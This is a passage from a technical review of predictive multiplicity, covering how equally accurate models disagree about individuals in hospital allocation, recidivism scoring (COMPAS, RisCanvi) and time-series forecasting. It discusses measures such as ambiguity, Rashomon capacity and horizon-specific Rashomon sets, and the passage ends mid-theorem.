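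Tulabandhula and Rudin also developed a related framework that combines prediction and decision-making, and used it to plan routes for a repair crew that doesn't know how likely each site is to fail. According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), under some conditions this framework is equivalent to robust optimisation over all models within ε of the best. *From Data to Uncertainty Sets* (2025) derives the uncertainty set from a model's loss function.

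Preparing for the worst is often expensive. Tulabandhula and Rudin themselves warn against uncertainty sets that are too wide. In their example, an ice cream parlour in Boston shouldn't budget for its largest possible summer sales in the middle of winter. If the two flood models are equally likely to be right, building the barrier costs the town 0.5 more than it saves on average. The barrier saves more than it costs on average only if the 7% model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

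Worst-case reasoning also doesn't account for how many models support a forecast or how well those models fit the data. If 99 models gave 2% and one gave 7%, the average expected damage would be 2.05, but the town would still build under the worst-case rule. A slightly larger tolerance can therefore reverse the decision by adding one extreme model.

The town could also be cautious by instead limiting how much it would regret its choice. If it builds and the probability is really 2%, it has spent 3 more than necessary in expectation. If it doesn't build and the probability is really 7%, its expected loss is 2 more than necessary. A town that wants to minimise the larger of these regrets will not build.

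Fear of a disaster also doesn't by itself justify using the worst-case model. If a flood would ruin the town, the damage figure of 100 is too low. With damage of 150, the average expected loss is 6.75, so the town should build even if it goes by the average. The case for using the worst-case model is strongest when nobody can defend particular weights for the models and a mistake would be irreversible.

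People may also disagree about which case is worst. If models give different estimates of a prisoner's risk of reoffending, the highest estimate is the worst case for public safety, but using it may keep a harmless person in prison. A rule tested in Catalonia uses the lowest estimate instead.

### One model used everywhere

If many institutions use the same model to make similar decisions, the people it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman (2022) regard this systematic exclusion as the main moral problem. They don't consider the choice of a near-optimal model arbitrary, since any such model serves the decision-maker's purpose. As a remedy, they propose that decision-makers choose models at random from the Rashomon set.

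Suppose a job applicant applies to ten employers, and 20% of the near-optimal models would accept them. If all ten employers use the same randomly chosen model, the applicant has an 80% chance of being rejected by every one. If each employer draws its own model independently, that chance falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The expected number of offers is two either way, but with a shared model the applicant gets either all ten or none.

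This works only if some of the near-equal models would accept the applicant. If none would, choosing among them at random changes nothing.

### Allocation multiplicity

In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine how often that happens when there are too few places for everyone who qualifies. In their opening example, ten people compete for five places. Six of them are qualified, but nobody knows which. A model picks five people, and four turn out to be qualified. Any other selection of four qualified people and one unqualified person would have been just as useful. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified people and 4 ways to choose one of the four unqualified people, so 15 × 4 = 60 allocations are equally useful. Two near-equal models might choose different ones.

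The number of possible selections grows very quickly. If 50 of 100 people are qualified and there are 25 places, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 21 qualified people and four unqualified ones.

Near-optimal models reach only some of these allocations, for several reasons. Researchers can't list every near-optimal neural network. They also select models by their loss on past data, not by how many qualified people are among each model's top choices. A model can have a poor loss and still rank people well, for instance if its probabilities are in the right order but all too close to 50%. Institutions usually give places to the people with the highest predictions, so someone just below the cut-off in every model never gets one. Finally, the data may lead every model to give some qualified people low predictions.

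Jain and colleagues tested this on partly synthetic patient records based on those of a large hospital, which had to decide whom to enrol in a care programme. In one version, a patient counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the following year, as 32% did. The hospital had places for 25% of patients. The researchers drew 1,000 patients at a time and collected near-equal models in four ways. They compared these with a partial lottery based on a single model, and with all the allocations that would have been equally useful. These are the averages over 250 simulations:

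| Source of allocations | Distinct allocations found | Places that went to qualified patients | Lowest illness ratio | Same outcome in two random allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different sets of predictors | 502 | 87.3% | 1.12 | 95% |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 87.7% | 1.12 | 97% |
| Reordered training data | 75 | 87.7% | 1.19 | 99% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54 | 87.7% | 1.18 | 99% |
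| Partial lottery | 1,000 | 86.9% | 1.11 | 94% |
| All equally useful allocations | – | – | 0.86 | 80% |

The illness ratio compares the number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients with the number among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. None of the four methods found an allocation that brought the ratio down to 1. Among equally sick patients, all the near-equal models gave lower predictions to Black patients on average, although race wasn't a predictor.

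The last column shows how often two allocations drawn at random would give a patient the same result. With near-equal models, they almost always did. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients didn't get a place in any of the allocations found, so it would not have helped them if every hospital had drawn its own model at random. Averaging the models didn't solve the problem either, since the patients selected this way were older than those in a random, equally useful allocation.

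The comparison with all equally useful allocations is somewhat unfair to the models, because people can identify those allocations only in hindsight. In the example with ten people, someone who picked five at random would get three qualified people on average, not four. Deliberately picking one of the 60 allocations would require knowing who is qualified. So part of the gap between 80% and 95–99% reflects missing information, and collecting more near-equal models wouldn't close that part. Jain and colleagues accept that these allocations may be hard to find with current information, but they argue that knowing they exist should encourage institutions to collect better data.

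### Lotteries among the qualified

Jain and colleagues also argue for drawing lots. They cite the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, equally qualified people should have an equal chance. If 25 qualified people apply for ten jobs, there are more than 3.2 million ways to fill them. A fixed ranking always favours the same ten, even if the differences in score are meaningless. If all 25 would do the job equally well, an employer loses nothing by drawing lots.

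The experiment used a partial lottery because employers and hospitals usually have only uncertain predictions. With 20 places, the 15 people with the highest predictions would get one automatically, and the next ten would enter a draw for the remaining five. Suppose five of these ten each have a 60% chance of being qualified and the other five each have a 55% chance. Choosing the first five would give 3 qualified people on average, compared with 2.875 from a draw with equal chances. This is a small reduction for giving ten people a chance instead of five. The partial lottery is also more targeted than choosing a whole model at random, which can change the results of people who weren't close to the cut-off.

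The experiment gives lotteries only modest support. In the version shown in the table, the partial lottery did slightly better than all four sets of models on both measures of fairness, and its share of places going to qualified patients was less than one percentage point lower. The results don't fully support Jain and colleagues' claim that the lottery outperformed the other methods on every fairness measure. When 55% of patients were qualified and there were places for 25%, models trained on different sets of predictors had a lower illness ratio (1.10 against the lottery's 1.14) and more varied outcomes. When 55% were qualified and there were places for half the patients, the lottery's share of places going to qualified patients was about two percentage points lower than the models'.

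A lottery can't correct a bias in the predictions that decide who enters it. If the models underestimate how sick Black patients are, many of those patients will rank too low to enter. A hospital would have to fix the data or let more patients into the lottery, which would give more places to people who need them less.

The people affected may not want a lottery. Meyer and co-authors (2025) surveyed people about ways to deal with near-equal models that disagree, and respondents tended to dislike randomised outcomes. They also objected to the usual practice of using a single model as if the others didn't exist. Their dislike of lotteries doesn't show that lotteries are unfair, and many school systems already use them to fill oversubscribed places. But an applicant may find losing a draw harder to accept than getting a low score, even if a different random seed would have changed the score.

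## How often equally accurate models disagree about the same person

The choice among these proposals matters more when models with nearly equal accuracy disagree often. If they disagree about one person in a hundred, an institution can send those cases to a reviewer and use any of the models for everyone else, but if they disagree about half, whoever picks the model also determines many of the outcomes. Published figures range from 4% of people to nearly all, partly because researchers count different things.

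### The ceiling on disagreement

The earlier bound limits discrepancy to twice the reference model's error rate plus ε. If the best model is wrong about 5% of people and ε is one percentage point, no near-optimal model can disagree with it about more than 11% of people. If it is wrong about 35%, the limit is 71%. Near-optimal models can therefore disagree far more about outcomes that depend heavily on chance, such as reoffending. Models that predict reoffending are often wrong in about a third of cases.

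Ambiguity can exceed the maximum disagreement between any two near-optimal models. Apicella and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks accurate enough that no two near-optimal ones could conflict on more than about 30% of the images, yet ambiguity reached about 50%.

### Early evidence from recidivism prediction

Marx and colleagues measured how close real problems come to this ceiling. They used eight American data sets with between 5,380 and 114,522 records, and predicted either rearrest or failure to appear in court. They balanced each data set so that both outcomes were equally common. The best linear classifiers they found were wrong on 31% to 38% of the training cases, so the ceiling on discrepancy ranges from 63% to 76% at a tolerance of one percentage point.

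They did not rely on a sample of models. They used integer programming, in which a solver works through all the linear classifiers and discards whole groups once it can prove that none of them could be the answer. It ran two kinds of search:

- For ambiguity, the solver takes one person at a time and finds the most accurate classifier that reverses the reference model's prediction for that person. The person counts if this classifier's error rate is within the tolerance.
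- For discrepancy, the solver looks among all the classifiers within the tolerance for the one that reverses the most predictions.

If the solver runs out of time, it still returns upper and lower limits on the answer.

For rearrest in the COMPAS data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17% at a tolerance of one percentage point. Across the eight data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. The COMPAS discrepancy is about a quarter of its upper bound. At that level, switching to one slightly less accurate classifier would change the prediction for one defendant in six.

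That classifier also did nearly as well on new people. Its test error was 34.5%, against 33.4% for the reference model, and the two models made different predictions for 15.1% of the test cases. With about 1,076 test cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so there is no good reason to prefer either model based on this test. The same tolerance is harder to defend on the largest data set, where a one-point gap would be about four standard errors, given roughly 22,900 test cases and a similar rate of disagreement.

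The 44% is the share of people for whom someone could construct a near-optimal classifier with the opposite prediction, and that classifier may change hardly anyone else's result. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) gives an extreme case. Suppose a model class is so flexible that, for each of 1,000 people, it contains a model that is wrong about that person and right about the other 999. At a tolerance of 0.1%, ambiguity can then be 100%, even though each of these models is 99.9% accurate. High ambiguity shows that for many people some good model gives them the opposite prediction, but not that a typical good model would.

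Conflicting predictions can also affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

### Conflicting probabilities

Models that make the same yes-or-no predictions can still disagree about a person's risk. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) show two models, with log losses of 0.41 and 0.42, that make the same predictions for all 400 points in an artificial data set. For one of those points, the first model gives a risk of 9.3% and the second gives 40%. A judge or doctor who sees the percentages could easily treat a person with a 9.3% risk differently from one with a 40% risk.

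They therefore compute a viable prediction range for each person, which runs from the lowest to the highest risk that any near-optimal model gives. Their method works for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability. For each person, they choose a series of target risks, such as 10% and 20%. For each target above the reference model's estimate, they find the lowest-loss model that gives the person at least that risk. For lower targets, they find the lowest-loss model that gives at most that risk. The lowest and highest targets whose models have a loss within the tolerance are the ends of the range.

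The user also has to decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. The table shows results from Watson-Daniels and colleagues at a tolerance of 1% in loss. Each cell gives ambiguity first, then discrepancy.

| Change in predicted risk | Breast cancer | Sleep apnoea | Rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 points | 82.7% / 22.4% | 99.9% / 13.9% | 100% / 19.0% |
| At least 20 points | 35.3% / 3.6% | 95.8% / 1.2% | 51.4% / 5.4% |
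| At least 30 points | 10.3% / 2.0% | 78.7% / 0.3% | 13.7% / 2.3% |
| At least 40 points | 3.3% / 1.4% | 22.1% / 0.1% | 5.3% / 1.3% |

The two measures differ widely in the sleep apnoea results. For 95.8% of patients, at least one near-optimal model changes the predicted risk by 20 points or more, but no single model does so for more than 1.2% of patients. A clinic that switched to another model in the set would therefore see few large changes.

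A 1% tolerance is also loose, since with 5,000 cases it allows models whose likelihood is only exp(−50) times the best model's. The data are probably strong evidence against many of the models at the ends of these ranges.

Equally accurate models disagree most about people whose predicted risk is near 50%, partly because in logistic regression, a change in the weighted sum that moves one person from 50% to 70% moves another from 5% to only 11%. The models also disagree more about people with unusual records. Fewer than 10% of those who shared their record with more than 20 others had ambiguous risks, because a model's error on a common record counts once for each person who has it.

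This may help explain why small groups can fare badly. In artificial data where the majority and minority followed different patterns, the minority had much higher ambiguity. In the rearrest data, a change of at least 20 points was possible for 98% of Hispanic people, 49% of white people and 39% of African Americans. But African Americans were the more affected group in the violent-rearrest results above, so which group is more affected depends on the outcome and the measure.

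### Rashomon capacity

Hsu and Calmon summarise the spread of one person's predictions in a single number, which also works when there are more than two possible outcomes. Let pᵢ be the list of probabilities that model i gives to the possible outcomes. Each model gets a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Then

Rashomon capacity = 2^C, where C = max over w of [ min over q of Σᵢ wᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ q) ]

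Here D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log₂(p/q) over the outcomes, which measures how far a prediction p is from q. For given weights, the inner step finds the prediction q that is closest on average to the models' predictions. The outer step sets the weights to make this average distance as large as possible. In information theory, C is the capacity of a communication channel, and here it measures how much someone could learn about which model was in use by seeing a single outcome drawn from that model's probabilities.

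The result is roughly the number of different answers a person could get. It is 1 when all the models give the same probabilities, and it equals the number of possible outcomes when, for each outcome, some model is certain of it. Hsu and Calmon prove that, for any one person, the full capacity can be recovered from no more models than there are outcomes. For a yes-or-no question, these are the models with the lowest and highest predictions, so the capacity follows directly from the viable prediction range. The formula gives these values:

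| Lowest and highest prediction | Rashomon capacity |
|---|---|
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 1.0002 |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 1.11 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 0 and 1 | 2 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, ambiguity counts predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 as a full conflict, but their capacity is almost 1. On the other hand, the scale makes large differences look small. Hsu and Calmon warn that a value above 1.1 may already be important. (Their appendix gives 1.3 for predictions of 0.10 and 0.50, which doesn't match the formula.)

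In one test, researchers trained 1,000 neural networks on COMPAS data and kept those with a loss below 0.685; the lowest loss was 0.68. For one 49-year-old with two prior offences, the remaining networks' scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.89. Forecasting 50% for everyone would give a log loss of 0.693, only slightly worse than the best network's, so a network could give some people extreme scores and stay within the tolerance.

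Combining trees reduced the spread. In data on adults' incomes, the 1% of people with the highest capacities had an average capacity of 1.72 across single decision trees and 1.01 across random forests.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

All these measures of conflict depend on the most extreme models in the set. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) also measures how often two typical models agree, for RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It predicts reoffending from 43 factors, such as a prisoner's age at the time of the crime, level of education and family support, and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Staff use the result when they advise on parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation.

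Singh and Castillo assembled records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. A person counted as a recidivist if they returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Determining this involves complicated legal rules, so they wrote a program to apply them and refined it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. They tested their models on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned.

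Their models are scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each factor and compare the total with a cut-off. No factor could have negative points, so a worse record could never lower the score and progress in prison could never raise it. The search had two stages:

1. A solver spent four hours looking for the most accurate scoring system, and repeated this with ten random seeds.
2. From each result, it searched for systems within the tolerance that had smaller gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. It kept every system whose largest gap was within 5% of the best it had found.

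With a tolerance of one percentage point, this produced 78 models. Two models chosen at random gave the same prediction for a random person in the test set 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the remaining roughly 30%, two random models disagreed about 30% of the time on average, as they would if 64 models made one prediction and 14 made the other.

The models agreed this often even though their points for the same factors varied widely. They disagreed mostly about people whose totals were close to the cut-off. Many of the 43 factors probably carry overlapping information, so models can divide the points among them differently and still rank most people similarly, as in the earlier regression with two highly correlated predictors.

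### The lowest possible agreement

To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out how low average agreement could be, given the models' error rates. Suppose there are K models and r of them are wrong about some person. Each of those r models conflicts with each of the K − r models that are right, so r(K − r) pairs conflict. The average of r over all people is fixed by the error rates. It equals μ, which is K times the average error rate. The number of conflicts is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible, because each additional error about the same person adds fewer conflicts than the one before. This gives

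average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − t(1 − t)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where t is the fractional part of μ. It appears because the number of models that are wrong about a person has to be a whole number.

The three models A, B and C from the start of this report make two mistakes each on ten cases, so μ is 0.6 and the formula gives a minimum agreement of 60%. Agreement would be that low if all six mistakes fell on different cases. But A and C are both wrong on case 1, so average agreement is 67%.

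Among many models with the same error rate e, average disagreement can reach at most about 2e(1 − e), which is also how often two models would disagree if their mistakes were unrelated. For 78 models with an error rate of 35%, close to that of the scoring systems on the test set, average agreement can be no lower than 54%. The observed agreement was 91%, so the models mostly make their mistakes about the same people.

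### Four rules for the contested cases

Singh and Castillo compared four ways to settle the remaining conflicts: combine the models in an ensemble, pick a model at random for each person, use the lowest risk that any model gives, or use the highest. Under the lowest-risk rule, a prisoner counts as likely to return only if all 78 models predict it. Of the four, this rule had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people who returned and the accuracy among people who did not. The table compares the lowest-risk rule with single models on the 2019 releases. The last row follows from the 29% return rate.

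| Model or rule | Accuracy | Wrongly flagged, among those who did not return | Missed, among those who returned | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as now used | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| Boosted trees | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% |
| Single scoring system | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest risk among 78 models | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |
| Predict that nobody returns | 71% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

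Accuracy alone is not very informative here, because predicting that nobody returns to prison would be 71% accurate. Compared with a single scoring system, the lowest-risk rule would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people but miss about 77 more who returned, and its balanced accuracy is about the same.

Singh and Castillo defend that trade-off on legal grounds. Criminal law traditionally resolves doubt in the defendant's favour, and prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule or find a rival model to contest it with. The lowest-risk rule automatically gives them the result they would get from a successful appeal. Each assessment also still comes from a single readable scoring system, unlike an assessment from an ensemble. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety.

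The statistical case is weaker, because the rule may have done well for a reason unrelated to conflict among models. People count as non-recidivists only five years after release, so the training data for 2015 to 2018 contained only people who had already returned. Recidivists made up about 55% of the training data but 29% of the test set. The single scoring systems wrongly flagged 26% of non-recidivists in the training data and 43% in the test data. When models flag too many people, any rule that flags fewer is likely to help. On the training data, the lowest-risk rule had lower balanced accuracy than the single systems (73.6% against 75.8%). A useful further test would be to raise one model's cut-off until it flagged as many people as the lowest-risk rule, then compare their mistakes.

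The rule's results also depend on how long someone searches for models, because each additional model can remove people from the flagged group but never add any. With a complete list of near-optimal models, the rule might miss many more of the people who return.

### Why RisCanvi showed less conflict

Noise in the outcomes doesn't explain the difference from the earlier recidivism studies, because the error rates were similar: about 35% for the RisCanvi scoring systems and 33% for the COMPAS classifiers. Part of the explanation is that the headline figures measure different things. The 91% is an average over pairs of models, while the 44% and 17% for COMPAS are worst cases. We can also calculate ambiguity for RisCanvi, from the share of people about whom the models are not unanimous:

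| Models | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Average disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, search of all linear classifiers | 44% | 17% | not reported |
| COMPAS, 1,100 logistic regressions | 10% | 7% | not reported |
| RisCanvi, 78 scoring systems | about 30% | not reported | 9% |

By this measure, RisCanvi is well within the range of 4% to 53% that Marx and colleagues found. The choice among 78 models could change the prediction for nearly a third of prisoners, although Singh and Castillo describe the conflict as "limited".

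The amount of disagreement found also depends on how the models are searched for. For the second row of the table, Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions in the ordinary way, with different penalties on the weights, and found less than a quarter of the ambiguity that the solver found on the same data. The RisCanvi search was for fair models, not for models that disagree, and it stopped before its results could be proved optimal, so its 30% is a minimum for the full set. The 91% could be too high or too low, because the missing models might agree with the others more or less often.

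Singh and Castillo found similar average agreement in random subsets of 5 to 25 models, so the number of models hardly affects the average. But the subsets all came from the same 78 models, so they can't reveal what the search missed. Frohnapfel and colleagues found with their 500 retrained trees on COMPAS that an incomplete search doesn't always miss much.

Singh and Castillo suggest another explanation, that their requirements excluded many models that would have disagreed. This is plausible because the COMPAS classifiers could give any factor positive or negative points, whereas every RisCanvi model had to treat a worse record as a sign of equal or higher risk. But extra requirements can still leave many models. When Marx and colleagues looked for COMPAS classifiers with similar accuracy for African Americans and other groups, they found 102 that were within 1% of the best on both overall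 accuracy and this measure of fairness. They don't report how often those 102 disagreed.

Separating these explanations would require running the same search on both data sets, with and without the extra requirements. For each person, the solver would look for the most accurate permitted model that reverses the prediction, with the tolerance measured from one common reference model. If the requirements are the main reason for the agreement, removing them should sharply raise ambiguity on the RisCanvi data, and adding them should lower it on COMPAS. If the incomplete search is the main reason, ambiguity on the RisCanvi data should rise well above 30% even with the requirements in place.

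Singh and Castillo leave this person-by-person check to future work. It would take a lot of computation, since their solver could not prove within four hours that it had found even one best model. But the solver wouldn't have to finish every search, because its upper and lower limits would separate prisoners whose prediction some permitted model can reverse from those whose prediction no permitted model can reverse, and from those for whom the answer is still unknown.

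## Whether equally accurate forecasts tell the same story over time

Most of the predictions so far were single answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Forecasters usually predict several steps at once, such as hospital admissions for each of the next four weeks. People who use these forecasts often care about the path the predictions form: whether admissions will rise, when they will peak and how high. Average error is calculated by scoring each step separately and averaging the scores, so it doesn't measure the path's shape.

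### Same errors, different paths

Suppose two models forecast electricity demand one hour and two hours ahead, once on Monday and once on Tuesday. Demand turns out to be 50 every time. Here are two sets of forecasts they might have made:

| Day of forecast | First set: model A | First set: model B | Second set: model A | Second set: model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 52, 52 | 48, 48 | 52, 48 | 48, 52 |
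| Tuesday | 48, 48 | 52, 52 | 48, 52 | 52, 48 |

Every forecast in the table is off by 2, and the two models are always 4 apart. Both models always forecast flat demand in the first set, but in the second, B forecasts a rise whenever A forecasts a fall.

Albini and colleagues use this kind of rearrangement to separate three levels of comparison. The pointwise level treats every forecast as a separate case, regardless of which day it was for or how far ahead it was made. The horizon-wise level compares all the one-hour forecasts with each other, then all the two-hour forecasts, and so on. The temporal level compares whole paths. In the table, only the temporal level distinguishes the first set from the second. They prove that, in general, moving forecasts between days within one horizon, in the same way for every model, leaves all pointwise and horizon-wise measures unchanged.

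At each level, the range is the largest gap between any two models in each case, averaged over the cases. The diameter is the largest average gap between any single pair of models. The diameter can never exceed the range, just as discrepancy can never exceed ambiguity.

They also compare three kinds of path. The first is the forecast trajectory, as in the table. The second is the series of forecasts a model makes for the same date as that date approaches. For example, a hospital that plans Friday's staffing from forecasts of 60, 75 and 62 patients, made on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, has to change its plan twice, while one that gets 60, 61 and 62 hardly has to change it. The third is the path of a model's errors across horizons.

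### What a low average error guarantees

Membership of the Rashomon set does limit how far apart two forecasts can be, but the limit is very loose. Suppose a model makes forecasts on T dates, each for the next H steps. If its mean squared error is at most L∗ + ε, its squared errors add up to at most TH(L∗ + ε). No single squared error can exceed that total, so every forecast lies within √(TH(L∗ + ε)) of the outcome. For any two models f and g in the set, it follows that

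gap between f and g at any one step ≤ 2√(TH(L∗ + ε))

With 100 dates, a seven-day horizon and a mean squared error of at most 4, a typical error is about 2, but the limit is 106. Extending the horizon to 28 days at the same mean squared error doubles the limit to 212, because the limit grows with the square root of the horizon, H. For mean absolute error, the limit grows in proportion to H.

Two models could reach this limit if both were perfect everywhere except at one step, where one was 53 too high and the other 53 too low. Albini and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in any sufficiently flexible model class, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. In the experiment below, the differences in size between paths stayed under 7% of their theoretical maximums. The limit also grows with the number of dates, since more dates allow more total error to be concentrated at one step.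 The theorem is therefore useful as a warning that the loss does not rule out large disagreements, but it is little help in estimating how much disagreement to expect.

Requiring the models to be close at every horizon does not solve this. Suppose the outcome is flat at 50, one model forecasts 50.1, 49.9 and 50.1, and the other forecasts 49.9, 50.1 and 49.9. The forecasts are always within 0.2 of each other, yet they move in opposite directions at every step. Albini and colleagues prove that, when the outcome is flat, models can disagree completely about direction, shape and timing under any positive limit on the gaps. These measures need care, however, because hardly anyone would act on a predicted change of 0.2.

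### An experiment with 19 network designs

Albini and colleagues trained 19 types of neural network on 11 public data sets, including cash withdrawals, electricity demand, exchange rates and weather. They varied the random seed, learning rate, batch size and, where possible, the length of history that the network received. This gave between 1,240 and 4,320 networks for each series.

They scored the networks by their mean absolute error, divided by the error of a naive forecast that repeats an earlier value. Each empirical Rashomon set contained every network within 5% of the best score on validation data, a held-out period just before the test period. The sets ranged from one network for US unemployment to 1,435 for the Australian dollar. They then measured how much the networks in each set disagreed over the test period.

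The table gives some of the results. A step is contested if at least one network in the set predicts a rise and another predicts a fall. The minority share is the share of networks that predict the opposite direction from the majority. The last column is the time between the earliest and latest forecast peaks, as a share of the horizon. For data sets with several series, each figure is the highest across the series.

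| Data | Contested steps | Average minority share | Spread in the timing of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cash withdrawals, daily | 51% | 9% | 19% |
| Spanish electricity prices | 66% | 10% | 45% |
| Zurich electricity demand | 70% | 13% | 30% |
| Weather in Jena | 100% | 33% | 80% |
| Bitcoin | 100% | 29% | 85% |
| Exchange rates | 100% | 41% | 80% |
| Average of all 11 data sets | 80% | 20% | 57% |

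The networks' forecasts agreed most where the series has a strong repeating pattern. People withdraw more cash on some days of the week than on others, and any accurate network has to learn that. Exchange rates have no such pattern, and their spread in timing reached 80%, the maximum for a five-day horizon. For every exchange-rate forecast, at least one near-optimal network predicted the peak on the first day and another predicted it on the last.

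The minority share is more informative than the share of contested steps, which, like ambiguity, counts a step as a conflict even if only one network disagrees with the rest. If the minority share averages 20%, there is still a lot of disagreement about whether the value will rise, because two networks drawn at random will predict opposite directions on between 20% and 32% of steps. When a share p of the networks is in the minority at a step, a random pair conflicts with probability of about 2p(1 − p). This is at least p, and for a given average p, its average is highest when p is the same at every step.

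Some of these conflicts might be between a tiny rise and a tiny fall, so Albini and colleagues also measured how steep the predicted changes were. On average, the steepest upward and downward predictions for a step were 57 degrees apart. If the two were equally steep, one network would predict a rise of about half the naive forecast's usual error, and another a fall of the same size. The extreme networks therefore predict meaningfully different changes, though this is again little evidence about typical pairs.

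### Gap size is a poor guide to direction and timing

A forecaster would not need these extra measures if models with close forecasts also agreed about direction and timing. To test this, Albini and colleagues took every pair of near-optimal networks on every forecast date, computed the average gap between the two paths, and correlated it with seven measures of how the paths differ. A rank correlation of 1 means that pairs with larger gaps always differ more on that measure, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives the average correlations over the data sets, with the lowest and highest values for the three kinds of path.

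| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The root-mean-square gap between the paths | 0.99 |
| Increments | The changes from each step to the next | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Volatility | How much each path moves per step | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Direction | Whether the paths rise and fall at the same steps | 0.09 to 0.26 |
| Shape | Whether they are high and low at the same times | 0.16 to 0.47 |
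| Spectrum | Whether they fluctuate at the same speeds | 0.04 to 0.31 |
| Timing | How far one path must shift to line up with the other | 0.10 to 0.27 |

The first correlation is close to 1 almost by definition, since both numbers measure the size of the gap. For direction and timing, the correlations are so weak that a forecaster who knows only the average gap learns very little about either. The relationship is stronger in some cases, reaching 0.64 for shape on one of the Australian demand series, but a forecaster would have to check it before relying on it.

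### Bitcoin and Queensland

In an example from Albini and colleagues, 75 of the 173 near-optimal Bitcoin networks predicted on one date that the price would be higher a week later, and 98 predicted that it would be lower. Their networks for electricity demand in Queensland gave different times for the next day's peak, which a grid operator with limited reserves would want to know. Of the 332 networks, 165 predicted that demand would peak that same evening, and 167 predicted that it would peak the following morning.

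These examples are more evenly split than most. On an average step, 29% of the Bitcoin networks disagree with the majority, compared with 43% in the example. The Queensland split may also be less serious than it looks. Electricity demand often peaks in the morning and again in the evening, and if a network forecasts two peaks of almost equal height, a small change in its forecast can move the maximum by half a day. An operator who saw both peaks would prepare for both, so it would be a mistake to read only the time of the maximum from each forecast.

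The tolerance matters here too. Seven-day Bitcoin forecasts issued on 388 consecutive days cover only about 55 separate weeks, so a 5% difference in error may well be due to chance. The Australian data include almost two years of half-hourly validation forecasts, which might be enough to show that some networks in the set are worse than the best one. Albini and colleagues suggest combining their approach with the Model Confidence Set, which would remove such networks. They report the selected networks' errors only for the validation period, so some of the disagreement in the test period may come from networks that were no longer near-optimal.

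### Point forecasts and probabilities

The study covers only point forecasts, which give one number per time step. This probably makes some conflicts look larger than they are. Two networks that forecast Bitcoin and nearly agree about the chance of a rise may still give point forecasts with opposite signs. Albini and colleagues leave probability forecasts to future work.

Probabilities for each step don't determine the probabilities of whole paths. Suppose a hospital's forecast gives a 50% chance of 300 admissions in week 2 and the same chance in week 4, with 100 admissions otherwise. One model might predict exactly one surge, equally likely in either week. Another might treat the two weeks as independent. Both give the same forecast for each week, but under the first model the hospital is certain to need 300 beds at some point, while under the second there is a 25% chance that it never will.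 To compare such models, a forecaster needs their probabilities for whole paths, for example in the form of many simulated futures.

### Near-optimal at which horizon?

An average over all horizons can also hide large differences in accuracy. Suppose model A has a mean squared error of 10 one day ahead and 30 a week ahead, while model B has 20 at both. Both average 20, but A is the better choice for planning tomorrow and B for planning next week.

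Kale, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting*, deal with this by defining a separate set for each horizon k:

R(k) = { f ∈ F : L(f, k) ≤ L∗(k) + ε(k) }

The inequality is the usual one, except that the loss, the lowest loss and the tolerance are all for forecasts k steps ahead. With a tolerance of 5 at both horizons, A belongs only to the one-day set and B only to the one-week set. The definition is sensible even if one doubts the theorem that Kale and colleagues build on it.

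Econometricians have developed statistical tests for the same problem. According to Albini and colleagues, Fosten and Gutknecht (2021) let the Model Confidence Set vary with the horizon, while Quaedvlieg (2021) and Monschang and co-authors (2026) select models with one joint constraint on all horizons. A joint test helps because false alarms accumulate across separate tests. If two models were equally accurate at all 48 half-hours of a day, testing each half-hour at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference at 2.4 of them on average. All these tests compare losses, so they can show whether one model is more accurate than another a week ahead, but not whether the two models predict a similar pattern over that week.

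In most of the data that Albini and colleagues examined, near-optimal networks' forecasts differed more at longer horizons. The average range of the forecasts rose from 2.1 times the naive forecast's error at the first step to 3.0 times at the last. For weekly cash withdrawals, however, the forecasts differed slightly less four weeks ahead than one week ahead.

### Does chaos shrink the set?

Kale and colleagues argue that the number of near-optimal models falls exponentially with the horizon in chaotic systems. In such a system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, which is why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. The maximum Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast they grow. Two states that are a distance δ apart will be about δ·exp(λk) apart after k steps. The theorem states that

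size of R(k) ≤ size of R(1) × exp(−βλk)

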